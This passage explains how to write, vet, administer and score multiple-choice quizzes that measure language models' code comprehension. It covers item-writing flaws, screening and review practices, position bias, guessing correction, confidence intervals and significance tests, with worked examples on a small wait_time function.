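The benchmark has 900 examples, and Lin and colleagues tested 72 models on it. A model got credit only if it chose the correct answer for every possible order of the options. The table shows results for two of the largest models, and its first row covers the original task of writing the revision.

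| Task | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the revision exactly | 50.3% | 48.7% |
| Type of change | 68.4% | 79.8% |
| Location, easy and hard | 74.7% and 69.0% | 64.2% and 58.3% |
| Choosing the revision, easy and hard | 84.2% and 76.7% | 97.1% and 90.9% |

All 72 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the score levels are out of date. The comparison still shows why splitting a task is useful, since a single score would have hidden the differences between the two models. Qwen and Llama were almost equal at writing revisions, but Qwen was much better at recognising the right revision and Llama was better at finding the place to make it.

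However, results on the separate questions don't fully explain success on the whole task. Llama failed at least one question in 49% of the cases where it had written exactly the right revision. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that it had memorised those revisions. They may be right, but the strict scoring could also be responsible, because each question was asked with its four options in all 24 possible orders, and a single wrong answer counted as a failure.

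### Rules from educational testing

Teachers have been writing multiple-choice questions for much longer than AI researchers have, and they have collected advice on how to do it. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. Several concern clues that let a test-taker find the key without knowing the subject. *Haladyna (2002)*, an online summary, lists them, and most carry over easily to code:

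- The key shouldn't stand out. If three options are short and the fourth explains in detail how the function handles an empty file, the fourth is probably right.
- The key shouldn't be the only option that repeats a word from the question. If the question asks about the queue and only one option mentions a queue, a model can match the words.
- Options shouldn't contain "always" or "never" without good reason, because test-takers learn that such statements are usually false.
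- Every option should fit the grammar of the question.
- No distractor should be absurd. A basketball score is not a plausible purpose for a file manager.

People often break these rules. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* covers 1,925 exam questions by 50 university teachers, and only 28.8% were free of flaws. Among the multiple-choice questions, 22.9% had implausible distractors, and 20.6% had a correct option that was longer than the others.

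Benchmarks for language models often contain badly written questions too. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 widely used benchmarks, none of them about code, against 19 question-writing rules from education. In seven of the benchmarks, the models flagged more than 90% of the questions for breaking at least two rules. The most common faults were unclear or indirect questions, options that didn't fit the question grammatically, and implausible distractors. Benchmarks from student exams had far fewer faults than those written by paid online workers or generated automatically.

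Ten models averaged 75% on questions with two or more faults and 83% on the others. The faults may have caused some of the wrong answers, in which case a lower score partly measures bad writing. But writers may also make more mistakes on difficult subjects, so the faults may not explain the whole gap.

A question can follow every rule and still be useless. For example, "How many conditions are there?" is clear and has one right answer, and three plausible wrong numbers are easy to find. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) cites research showing that multiple-choice questions are much harder to write about analysis and evaluation than about basic recall. The rules improve a question's wording, but the expert's list of what a maintainer must know keeps the quiz on subjects that matter.

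### The cost of expert time

Writing the questions takes a lot of time from experts who are hard to find. Sabetto and colleagues call quiz creation time-intensive and say it has to become faster before the method is practical for uncommon legacy languages. Even a quiz built from existing material takes a lot of human work. Two doctoral students working on *CodeReviewQA* each judged about 3,000 examples and settled their disagreements over 46 rounds to get 900 usable code reviews. They kept 13%, mostly because the rest were unclear or unsuitable. The developers of the quantum computing test are experienced, but they say they often can't work out why a question fails.

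Teams increasingly ask language models to write drafts. A cautious approach is to let people decide what to ask and have the model fill in the details. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested whether people understood code they had just written with AI help. The researchers wrote 12 question templates, and GPT-5.2 completed them with details from each participant's code. No expert could have written those questions in advance, because the code didn't exist yet. Arvan and colleagues used ChatGPT in a similar way for their output and syntax questions, and discarded drafts that were ambiguous or revealed what the code was for.

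Elkoussy and Perez handed much more of the work to a model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, wrote the questions, the correct answers and three distractors for each question, then rewrote the correct answers in the style of the distractors so that they wouldn't stand out. This produced more than 9,000 questions, which no small group of experts could have written by hand. But when the same model took the finished quiz, it chose the key only about 66% of the time, even after the researchers had corrected some of the keys. Either the model could not reliably answer questions it had written, or many of those questions were unclear.

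Model-written distractors can also be correct. MMLU-Pro, a revised version of a general-knowledge benchmark, uses them to make the questions harder. According to Balepur and colleagues, the share of questions with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the key is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change". An expert has to check each question for such mistakes, so a draft saves time only if checking it takes less work than writing the question from scratch.

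## Vetting the quiz

Even experts make mistakes when they write questions, so someone has to vet the draft by checking that each question is clear, its key is right and every distractor is wrong. Balepur and colleagues, who built the BenchMarker checking tool, surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found no report of quality control for 23% of them.

People can review the questions, run any answer option that is a program, and compare many models' answers to find questions whose answer key may be wrong. These methods miss different errors, so a careful team uses more than one.

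### Review by people

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *LongBench v2*, describe an unusually thorough human review. Their benchmark tests how well models understand long texts. It has 503 four-option questions, of which 50 are about code repositories, the collections of files that make up software projects. The team hired 97 writers who had or were studying for university degrees, and picked 24 of them as expert reviewers. Each question went through the same steps:

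1. The writer uploaded files that they had read or used themselves, then wrote the question, four options, the key and the evidence for it. The instructions ruled out simple look-ups, counting large numbers and artificial difficulty.
2. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash) tried to answer. If all three chose the key, the writer had to make the question harder.
3. A reviewer checked the question against the rules and then answered it, using the original files and a search tool. After 15 minutes the reviewer could give up.
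4. The reviewer then saw the key and the evidence, and judged whether the key was objective and fully correct.
5. The writer had to revise the question if the reviewer objected to it or had answered it correctly within three minutes. The team allowed up to five revisions.

Writers earned 100 yuan for an accepted question and nothing for a rejected one. They could earn up to 50 yuan more for a long document, and another 50 if at least two of the models failed and the reviewer could not solve the question within ten minutes. Reviewers earned 25 yuan per question. Collecting the data took more than two months and cost about 100,000 yuan.

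Paying for difficulty is risky because an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key also makes models and reviewers fail. The main protection is the reviewer's judgment of the key. Reviewers rejected 4% of submissions for a wrong answer, another 4% for breaking the rules and 7% for being too easy.

Having reviewers answer before they see the key is good practice, because a reviewer who knows the intended answer may only look for reasons to accept it. But a reviewer's answer gives the key independent support only when the two match. The experts matched the key on 22 of the 50 code questions (44%). On the other 28, they chose a distractor or gave up, then accepted the key after reading the writer's evidence. The writers may well have been right, since they knew the files better. But for those 28 questions, the check depended on how well a reviewer could judge someone else's evidence about a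 project they had just failed to work out.

In a final check, the team examined a sample of 70 questions and found 68 fully correct, which suggests an error rate of about 3%. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. A random sample of 70 would contain only about seven code questions, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. The checkers judged each answer key from the writer's evidence, so they could have missed a line elsewhere in the project that contradicts the answer.

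The 44% is a poor guide to how well programmers understand code. The review process removed questions that an expert could answer quickly, and the experts could stop after 15 minutes. Half of the code repositories had more than 167,000 words. A programmer with a whole day for each question would probably do much better.

### Removing questions that models find easy

The three-model screen in *LongBench v2* lowers scores by design. Suppose three models each answer 60% of the draft questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right on 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the questions. If the evaluator discards these, each model's accuracy on the rest is

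(60 − 21.6) / (100 − 21.6) = 49%

The models are as capable as before, but their scores have fallen by 11 points. If all three models got exactly the same questions right, the screen would remove those questions and their scores would drop to zero.

GPT-4o-mini, one of the three screening models, scored 29.3% on the finished benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o, which was not in the screen, scored 50.1%. Bai and colleagues attribute the low scores of small models to their size, but the screen probably accounts for some of the gap, because writers had to rework every question that all three screening models answered correctly. Scores on a screened quiz therefore don't measure absolute ability, and comparisons between a screening model and other models are not quite fair.

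The screen had another problem with code. The three models could read at most 128,000 tokens, which are pieces of text usually shorter than a word, and the team cut the middle out of anything longer. The models therefore received only part of the project for at least half of the code questions. A question could pass the screen as difficult because the relevant file was missing.

*HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that assist scientists, leaves out multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered correctly, to make it less likely that models can rely on what they learned in training. Screening out such questions also makes a quiz harder, so it separates strong models better. However, it tends to increase the proportion of questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key. Capable models will seldom all choose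 the answer that the key marks as correct, so nearly all 30 questions remain. If the screen removes 400 others, the share with a wrong key rises from 3% to about 5%.

An alternative is to send the hardest and easiest questions back to experts instead of discarding them automatically. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering quiz, sent back the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly. The experts removed two of these 40 questions and returned 19 for revision. The easy questions are worth checking because a question that every model gets right may contain a clue to the answer.

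### Running the options

A reviewer can easily overlook a small fault in a program, so it is safer to run any option that consists of code. Nguyen Manh and colleagues did this for three of the coding tasks in CodeMMLU:

- In code completion (163 questions), the model chooses a function that meets a description. The right answers come from HumanEval, and language models wrote the distractors.
- In the fill-in-the-blank task (2,129 questions), the team took solutions from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, and removed a condition or statement. Language models again wrote the wrong alternatives.
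- In code repair (76 questions), the key is the change that fixes a faulty program from a collection called QuixBugs. The distractors are other plausible changes that don't fix it.

The team ran the distractors against test cases, each pairing an input with the output a correct program must produce. They kept a distractor only if it ran and passed fewer than half of the tests.

It may seem odd to accept a wrong answer that passes any tests at all. But a program is wrong if it fails on even one input that it should handle, and it may work on many others. Take the `wait_time` function from the previous section, which shortens the wait from 5 to 2 if the priority is above 3 and then doubles it if the queue is above 10. Four tests might cover priorities 2 and 4, each with queues of 3 and 12. The correct results are 5, 10, 2 and 4. All three versions in this table are wrong:

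| Faulty version | Tests passed | Result under the CodeMMLU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns 10 | 1 of 4 | Keep |
| Checks the queue before the priority | 3 of 4 | Discard |
| Doubles the wait for a queue of exactly 10 as well | 4 of 4 | Discard |

The last version passes every test because none of them uses a queue of exactly 10. An evaluator who relied on these tests alone would mistake it for a second correct answer. The 50% rule reduces the risk that a distractor is correct, but it also removes near misses such as the second version, which would be the best test of careful reading. A more ambitious evaluator could keep the near misses and, for each one, have an expert confirm an input on which it fails.

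CodeMMLU's largest coding task has 6,006 questions about what happens when a program runs, such as whether it finishes normally, stops with an error or exceeds a time limit. The answer key comes from running the program, which is reliable for most outcomes. However, a program that exceeds the time limit on one computer may finish in time on another.

Running code can't show whether a question is clearly worded, and it doesn't help with questions of general knowledge. The team had three older models score each of its more than 11,000 knowledge questions for completeness, clarity and relevance to programming. They then checked 100 questions per subject by hand to see whether this filter worked.

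### Using model agreement to find wrong keys

Elkoussy and Perez could not check their answer options by running them, because the SWE-QA questions ask for explanations of how parts of a project work together. They also had 9,072 questions, far too many to review by hand. The model that wrote the questions and answer keys has only 3 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). People checked the prompts on a subset of the data but did not check every key.

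To find mistakes, the researchers compared the answers of 12 models, leaving out the three smallest ones they tested. They flagged a key if fewer than three models chose it and at least 11 of the 12 agreed on another option. This flagged 66 keys. The researchers checked ten by hand, found the models were right each time, and changed all 66.

All ten sampled flags were right, which is encouraging, but if only three-quarters of all flags were right, a sample of ten would still contain no errors about one time in 18. A larger problem is that the researchers checked only flagged questions, so they have no estimate of how many wrong keys remain among the other 9,006. The rule requires near unanimity, so it would not flag a question if eight models chose the right answer and four chose the wrong key.

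Some keys may still be wrong. At most three of the 15 models chose the key on roughly 900 questions, about a tenth of the total, whereas random guessing would lead nearly four to choose it on average. Elkoussy and Perez consider these questions difficult, and many probably are. But one of their examples asks whether a piece of code might "introduce unnecessary dependencies or side effects", and competent programmers could disagree about what is unnecessary. Low accuracy on such a question may mean that it has no single right answer.

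Agreement also fails when models share a mistake. If the model that wrote the key misread the code and the other models misread it the same way, they will all choose the wrong key and the question will look sound. If the key is right but nearly all the models choose the same distractor, the rule will flag the key, and an evaluator who corrects flagged keys automatically will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

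Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 general-knowledge questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among three wrong options. Overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Wrong answer keys could inflate the 60%, because two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly keyed question count as making the same mistake. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the answers of 12 models as 12 independent pieces of evidence.

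*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even larger overlap on a multiple-choice law test, where models that missed a question chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't reliably identify the right answer either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, an older model, on difficult science questions. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

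Agreement between models therefore helps decide which questions an expert should look at first, but it can't establish that a key is right. The expert should also check a random sample of unflagged questions, because only that can show how many errors the models missed.

### Statistics for each question

Test designers have long used simple statistics to find faulty questions. Difficulty is the share of test-takers who choose the correct answer, so a high value means an easy question. Discrimination is how much better strong test-takers do on the question than weak ones. A simple way to calculate it is to rank test-takers by their scores on the rest of the quiz, then subtract the share of correct answers in the lower half from the share in the upper half. Counting how often test-takers choose each distractor also helps.

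Suppose ten models answer two questions about `wait_time`, with the options 2, 4, 5 and 10. The table shows how many models chose each option.

| Inputs and key | Models | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority 4, queue 12; key 4 | Stronger five | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Priority 4, queue 12; key 4 | Weaker five | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Priority 3, queue 10; key 2 | Stronger five | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
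| Priority 3, queue 10; key 2 | Weaker five | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the inputs 4 and 12, seven of ten models chose the correct answer, so the difficulty is 0.7. The discrimination is 5/5 − 2/5 = 0.6, which is good. No model chose 5, so that distractor was ineffective on this question.

For the inputs 3 and 10, the difficulty is 0.4 and the discrimination is 1/5 − 3/5 = −0.4. The weaker models matched the key more often than the stronger ones, four of which chose 5. This should make the evaluator suspect that the key is wrong. Running the function confirms that the right answer is 5, because neither input is above its limit. The expert had misremembered the priority limit as "3 or more". With the key corrected, the discrimination is 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.6.

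Agreement between reviewers needs a correction for chance. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 40 questions. Both accept 30, both reject four, and they disagree on six, with each accepting three that the other rejects. They agree on 85% of the questions, but since each accepts 33 of the 40, they would agree on about 71% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that is possible:

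κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct judgments. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' mistakes in maths lessons. Their kappas with one another were between 0.76 and 0.78, but their kappas with the human reviewers' agreed answers were only between 0.52 and 0.60.

With data from many models, researchers can fit a curve to each question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the formula

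P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where P is the probability that a model chooses the key and θ is the model's ability. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The other letters describe the question: b is its difficulty, a its discrimination, c the lowest probability of choosing the key, which is often near chance, and d the highest probability that even a very able model can reach. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If stronger models increasingly avoid the key, the key may be wrong. Land and Bikel looked for this pattern in seven benchmarks with the answers of 114 models, and 95% of their 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys. A language model made the reference judgments behind that figure, so it could share some of the errors it was supposed to catch. Some of the wrong keys came from older benchmarks whose questions the newer ones had reused.

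A bad statistic is only a reason to look at a question more closely. According to *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026), a question can also have a bad statistic because it tests some other skill, such as coping with an unusual format. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 had real flaws. No single statistic found all the faulty questions.

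Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Most people evaluating a specialised code quiz will not have that many. The L8WAIT quiz was run on four models, too few for these statistics to be reliable, so vetting such a quiz depends mainly on its human reviewers.

Corrected questions need vetting too. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to fix writing errors in an existing quiz. The share of questions that broke at least two writing rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced new errors into more than half of the questions.

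### How wrong keys change the score

If the answer key is wrong for a share w of the questions, a model that always answers correctly scores 1 − w. With two errors in the key of a 40-question quiz, it scores 95%. A model can score higher only by giving wrong answers that match the errors in the key.

The models' scores on the basic L8WAIT quiz give a little reassurance about its answer keys. The models averaged 96% with comments on the 20 questions, and one wrong key would have limited a perfect model to 95%. The keys are therefore probably correct, unless the models made the same mistake as the experts.

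Wrong answer keys matter most when scores are high. If the best models score 95% and nobody knows how many keys are wrong, the missing 5% could come from wrong keys or from the models' mistakes. To separate the two, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up questions from 15 benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They found that the leading models of the time still failed some simple problems, including elementary-school maths, and that errors in the original answer keys had helped to hide this.

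Wrong keys can also put models in the wrong order. A model's score is

score = (1 − w) × a + w × s

where a is its accuracy on questions with right keys and s is how often it chooses the marked option on questions with wrong keys. Suppose 20% of the keys are wrong. A strong model with a = 85% and s = 5% scores 69%. A weaker model with a = 75% that often makes the same mistakes as the question writer, so that s = 60%, scores 72% and ranks higher.

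Something like this may have happened in SWE-QA, which has a strange ranking. These are six of its 15 models:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 74% |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 4 billion | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote the keys | 3 billion | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 61% |

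DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, scored 11 points below a model with 4 billion parameters. Elkoussy and Perez tentatively suggest that this is because DeepSeek-R1 uses only part of its network at a time, which might make it harder to connect separate pieces of code. Errors in the answer keys are another possible explanation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), when a weak model beats a strong one on a question, the cause is often a fault such as a plausible but wrong reference answer. A key written by a small model may well contain mistakes that other small models also make. This explanation is an inference, as nobody appears to have measured the error rate of the SWE-QA keys.

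Revising a flawed benchmark has changed a model's ranking before. About 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are invalid. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score in a comparison on the original set and the second-highest on a version revised by other researchers.

On the other hand, DeepSeek-R1 also did poorly on CodeMMLU's coding tasks, where the researchers confirmed many of the answer keys by running code. It scored 38%, against 45% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. Nguyen Manh and colleagues think the model reasons too much about simple questions. This could have hurt it on SWE-QA as well. To test whether the SWE-QA keys are at fault, experts could write new ones for a few hundred randomly chosen questions without seeing the originals. If DeepSeek-R1 moved well up the ranking on those questions, the original keys would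 be the likely cause of its poor result.

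## Giving the quiz and calculating the score

The evaluator gives the quiz to a model and turns its replies into a score. Some choices in how this is done can change the score by more than the gap between two models.

### From prompt to mark

A typical prompt contains a short instruction, the code, one question and its lettered options. For example, the question might be what `wait_time` returns for priority 4 and queue 12, with the options 2 (A), 4 (B), 5 (C) and 10 (D). The model replies "The answer is B". A script finds the letter, matches it to the answer key and gives the model one mark. It is best to ask each question in a separate conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

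A script can easily misread which option a model chose. The script that Nguyen Manh and colleagues used for CodeMMLU accepted only a bare letter or a phrase such as "answer is B", so a correct reply such as "The function returns 4" would be counted as unanswered. A more lenient script that takes the first match would record D for the reply "At first sight the answer is D, but the priority is above 3, so the answer is B", and mark it wrong even though B is correct. The evaluator can prevent most of these errors by asking for the final answer on a separate line in a fixed form, and by reading a sample of the replies, including all those in which the script found no letter.

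Some replies name no option. Suppose a model gets 30 of 37 questions right and four wrong, and gives no usable answer to the other three. Its score is 30/37, or 81%, if these three count as wrong, and 30/34, or 88%, if the evaluator leaves them out. Counting them as wrong is safer, because otherwise a model could raise its score by not answering difficult questions. But if the model could answer these questions correctly and only failed to follow the required format, the 81% partly measures formatting. The results should therefore state how many replies were unusable.

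An evaluator who can access a model's token probabilities can avoid this problem. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator can take whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) used this method for most of its tests. The method always produces an answer, but the model can't work anything out first. Written answers are also less sensitive to the order of the options when the two methods disagree, according to research cited in *Bits or permutations?* (2026).

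The wording of the prompt seems to matter less than it used to, at least for models that reason before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools. One prompt asked for the answer, another described the model as an expert and prescribed a method, and a third demanded only a letter. None of the six stronger models' scores changed by more than one percentage point. However, these questions were not about code, and demanding only a letter hurts accuracy more when a model has no separate reasoning phase.

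### Reasoning before the answer

In an early test of step-by-step reasoning, Nguyen Manh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's CodeMMLU scores fell when the prompt told it to reason first. In one case, the model began with an unnecessary analysis of a definition and then chose the wrong option. The researchers argue that many of the questions test knowledge, which a model either has or lacks, so extra reasoning mostly creates opportunities for error.

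In Ku's more recent results, the two models whose reasoning phase could be switched off, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, both scored higher with it on. On the 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8% with reasoning and 95.5% without, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% and 95.4%. Almost all of Claude's gain came from questions about logical arguments, where it improved by 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 points on reading comprehension.

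Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that DeepSeek-V4 scored lower on general-knowledge questions with its reasoning mode on. They suspect that it overthinks simple questions. This suggests that on a code quiz, reasoning should help most when the model has to trace a program and least when it has to recall what a command does. The gaps in Ku's results are large enough that a score means little unless the evaluator says whether reasoning was on.

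### The order of the options

A model may prefer a particular letter regardless of which answer it labels. Nguyen Manh and colleagues tested this by asking the same code-completion questions four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, then C, then D. The table gives the accuracy of six models, all now old.

| Model | Key at A | Key at B | Key at C | Key at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
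| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 0% | 90% | 14% | 0.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 4% | 1% | 94% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51% | 43% | 48% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 78% | 71% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 81% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79% | 77% | 82% | 85% |

CodeLlama-7B-Python evidently chose B almost every time. Its average over the four positions is 26%, about what random guessing would give, yet it could write working solutions to about 40% of the same problems. Neither the 0% nor the 90% is a useful measure of how well it understands code. The closely related Instruct version chose C most often. The stronger models' scores changed much less with the position of the correct answer, but GPT-4o's gap of 10 points would still change its place in many rankings.

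Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models on general-knowledge questions. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its accuracy differed by 3.6 points between the best and worst answer positions. For DeepSeek-V4 the gap was 8.1 points, which fell to 1.5 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Models with a long reasoning phase were almost unaffected by position. But the prompt can also introduce a preference. Adding five worked examples increased the gap for the small model Qwen3-1.7B from 15 to 57 points. The researchers suggest that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed.

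Newer models can still choose answers by position when they have little other information. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal quizzes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the options but not the question. It was right 12% of the time when the correct answer was A and 65% when it was D, because it picked the last option far more often than the first. Controlling the order of the options is therefore especially important when a code quiz is given without the code.

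The simplest precaution is to shuffle the options of each question once, so that a model's bias toward B helps on some questions and hurts on others. But in a short quiz, chance could easily put 13 of 37 correct answers at the same letter, so it is better to spread the correct answers evenly over the letters and shuffle only the distractors.

Full rotation is more thorough. The evaluator asks each question once for every position of the key, moving all the options along by one place each time. For the `wait_time` question, whose key is 4, a model that always picks B would do as follows:

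| Options A to D | Letter of the key | Model that always picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 10 | B | Right |
| 10, 2, 4, 5 | C | Wrong, chooses 2 |
| 5, 10, 2, 4 | D | Wrong, chooses 10 |
| 4, 5, 10, 2 | A | Wrong, chooses 5 |

Its average is 25%, exactly the chance level. Rotation also reveals which questions a model gets right in every order, which it gets wrong with the same option every time, and on which it changes its mind. Ok and colleagues call the share of questions on which the chosen option changes the flip rate. Every such question includes at least one wrong answer, so the flip rate can't exceed

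number of options × (1 − accuracy)

A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can therefore change its mind on at most 20% of them.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 models with every correct answer moved to the same letter. On benchmarks with more than two options, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 points between the best and worst letters. In about 15% of the pairs of models, which one scored higher depended on which letter was used. These were openly available models, most of them from before 2026, and they answered without reasoning, so the figures probably overstate the effect for the best current systems.

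Combining a model's answers from several orders of the options makes them more stable, but not necessarily correct. One method that Ok and colleagues tested combines the probabilities from an order and its reverse. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which a model consistently chose the same wrong option also rose, by 6.2 points.

A stricter rule gives credit only if the model answers correctly in every order. A model that always picks B then scores zero, and a random guesser passes a four-option question in all four rotations only 0.4% of the time. The rule also heavily penalizes occasional errors. If a model has a 90% chance of being right each time and its errors are unrelated, it passes all four rotations 66% of the time. Lin and colleagues' *CodeReviewQA* tests all 24 possible orders, which the same model would pass only 8% of the time. A strict score therefore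 measures consistency as well as accuracy, and is easier to interpret alongside the ordinary accuracy score.

### Correcting for guessing

Rotation removes the benefit of a preferred letter, but lucky guesses still add to the score. The earlier formula for combining luck and knowledge also works in reverse, to estimate the share of answers that a model knew. With k options, this gives the usual correction:

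corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The corrected score is 0% at the chance level and 100% for a perfect quiz. With four options, the 84% that models scored on the advanced L8WAIT quiz without comments becomes (0.84 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 79%. The 75% they scored with no code becomes about 67%. The gap grows from 9 points to 12 because the correction increases every difference by a third.

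Correcting for guessing is useful for comparing quizzes with different numbers of options. A score of 60% becomes 47% with four options but only 20% with two. The correction can't change the ranking of models that took the same quiz, and it adds no information about any of them.

Like the formula it comes from, the correction ignores informed guessing, so it counts any informed guesses that contributed to the 75% as knowledge. It can also give a meaningless result when a model strongly prefers one letter. CodeLlama's score of 0% when the correct answer was at A would become −33%, which can't be a share of known answers.

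### The uncertainty of a short quiz

Another set of 37 questions about the same program would probably have produced a different score. A confidence interval shows roughly how different. If a model gets 31 of 37 questions right, its accuracy is 83.8%, and the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from 69% to 92%. With accuracy p, N questions and z = 1.96, the interval is

[p + z²/(2N) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

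A simpler method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the score, but it is unreliable for scores near 100%. For 37 correct answers out of 37, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 91% to 100%.

The calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. Experts usually choose questions deliberately, so the interval is only a rough guide. It also doesn't indicate how the model would do on a different program. The evaluator would need roughly 200 questions to narrow the interval to about 5 points either way at this level of accuracy.

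Repeating a quiz doesn't make up for having few questions. In the L8WAIT study, four models each took a 37-question quiz three times, producing 444 answers. If these were answers to 444 different questions, the margin of error would be only about 3.4 points. But there are still just 37 questions, and if they happen to be unusually easy, the scores will be too high in every run.

Repeating the quiz does little to make the score more certain. Suppose a model always gets 28 of the 37 questions right, always gets three wrong, and gets the other six right half the time. Its expected score is again 31. The measured score is uncertain because it depends on which questions the experts happened to write and how the model happened to answer those six. More runs reduce only the uncertainty from the model's answers.

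| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 37 questions, one run | 6.1 points |
| 37 questions, three runs | 5.4 points |
| 37 questions, unlimited runs | 5.1 points |
| 74 questions of the same kind, one run | 4.3 points |

Repeated runs are still useful because they show how much a model's answers vary. Ku had GPT-5 answer each law-school question five times, and it gave the same answer every time on 93% of them. Taking the most common of the five answers raised its score from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 of about 28 mistakes. Most of GPT-5's mistakes therefore seem to have been slips, although Ku describes the strongest models' errors as largely consistent across runs.

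*On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with comprehension questions from an experiment on human programmers. Each question was put to the model several times, and the most common answer was counted. This measure is reasonable, but it gives the model several attempts, while a programmer who asks the model a question once gets only one answer.

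Testing more models doesn't add questions either. Models tend to make the same mistakes, and one ambiguous question can make all of them lose a mark. An average over four models describes those four a little more precisely, but it still depends on the same 37 questions.

### Comparing two conditions

Evaluators often want to know whether a change, such as removing the code or switching reasoning on, affects the score. Suppose a model gets 31 of 37 questions right with the code and 28 without it. The confidence intervals are 69% to 92% and 60% to 87%. Their large overlap doesn't settle whether removing the code made a difference, because both scores come from the same questions. The difficulty of those questions affects both scores and cancels out in the comparison.

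McNemar's test uses only the questions that the model got right in one condition and wrong in the other. If the code made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven under that assumption, and researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Right only with the code | Right only without the code | Net gain | p-value |
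|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |

A net gain of three questions is weak evidence either way. For the gain to be statistically significant in a single run, the code would have to turn at least six wrong answers into right ones without turning any right answers wrong. The L8WAIT scores are averages over four models and three runs, so the evaluator would first average the results for each question and then compare the 37 pairs of averages. The published averages don't show how many answers changed in each direction.

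Ku's experiment with reasoning shows that a short quiz can fail to detect a real difference. On a newly released test of 77 questions, GPT-5 with reasoning correctly answered four questions that it had missed without reasoning, and it lost none. The difference was 5.2 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.125. On the 1,037 older questions, it gained 38 and lost three. That difference was smaller, at 3.4 points, but the larger number of questions brought the p-value below 0.001.

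Counting how many answers switch between right and wrong also reveals instability that average scores hide. When Ku shuffled the options for a small model based on DeepSeek-R1, 150 right answers became wrong and 158 wrong ones became right, but the score barely moved, from 56.7% to 57.5%. For GPT-5, only five results changed.

### How a few questions can change a ranking

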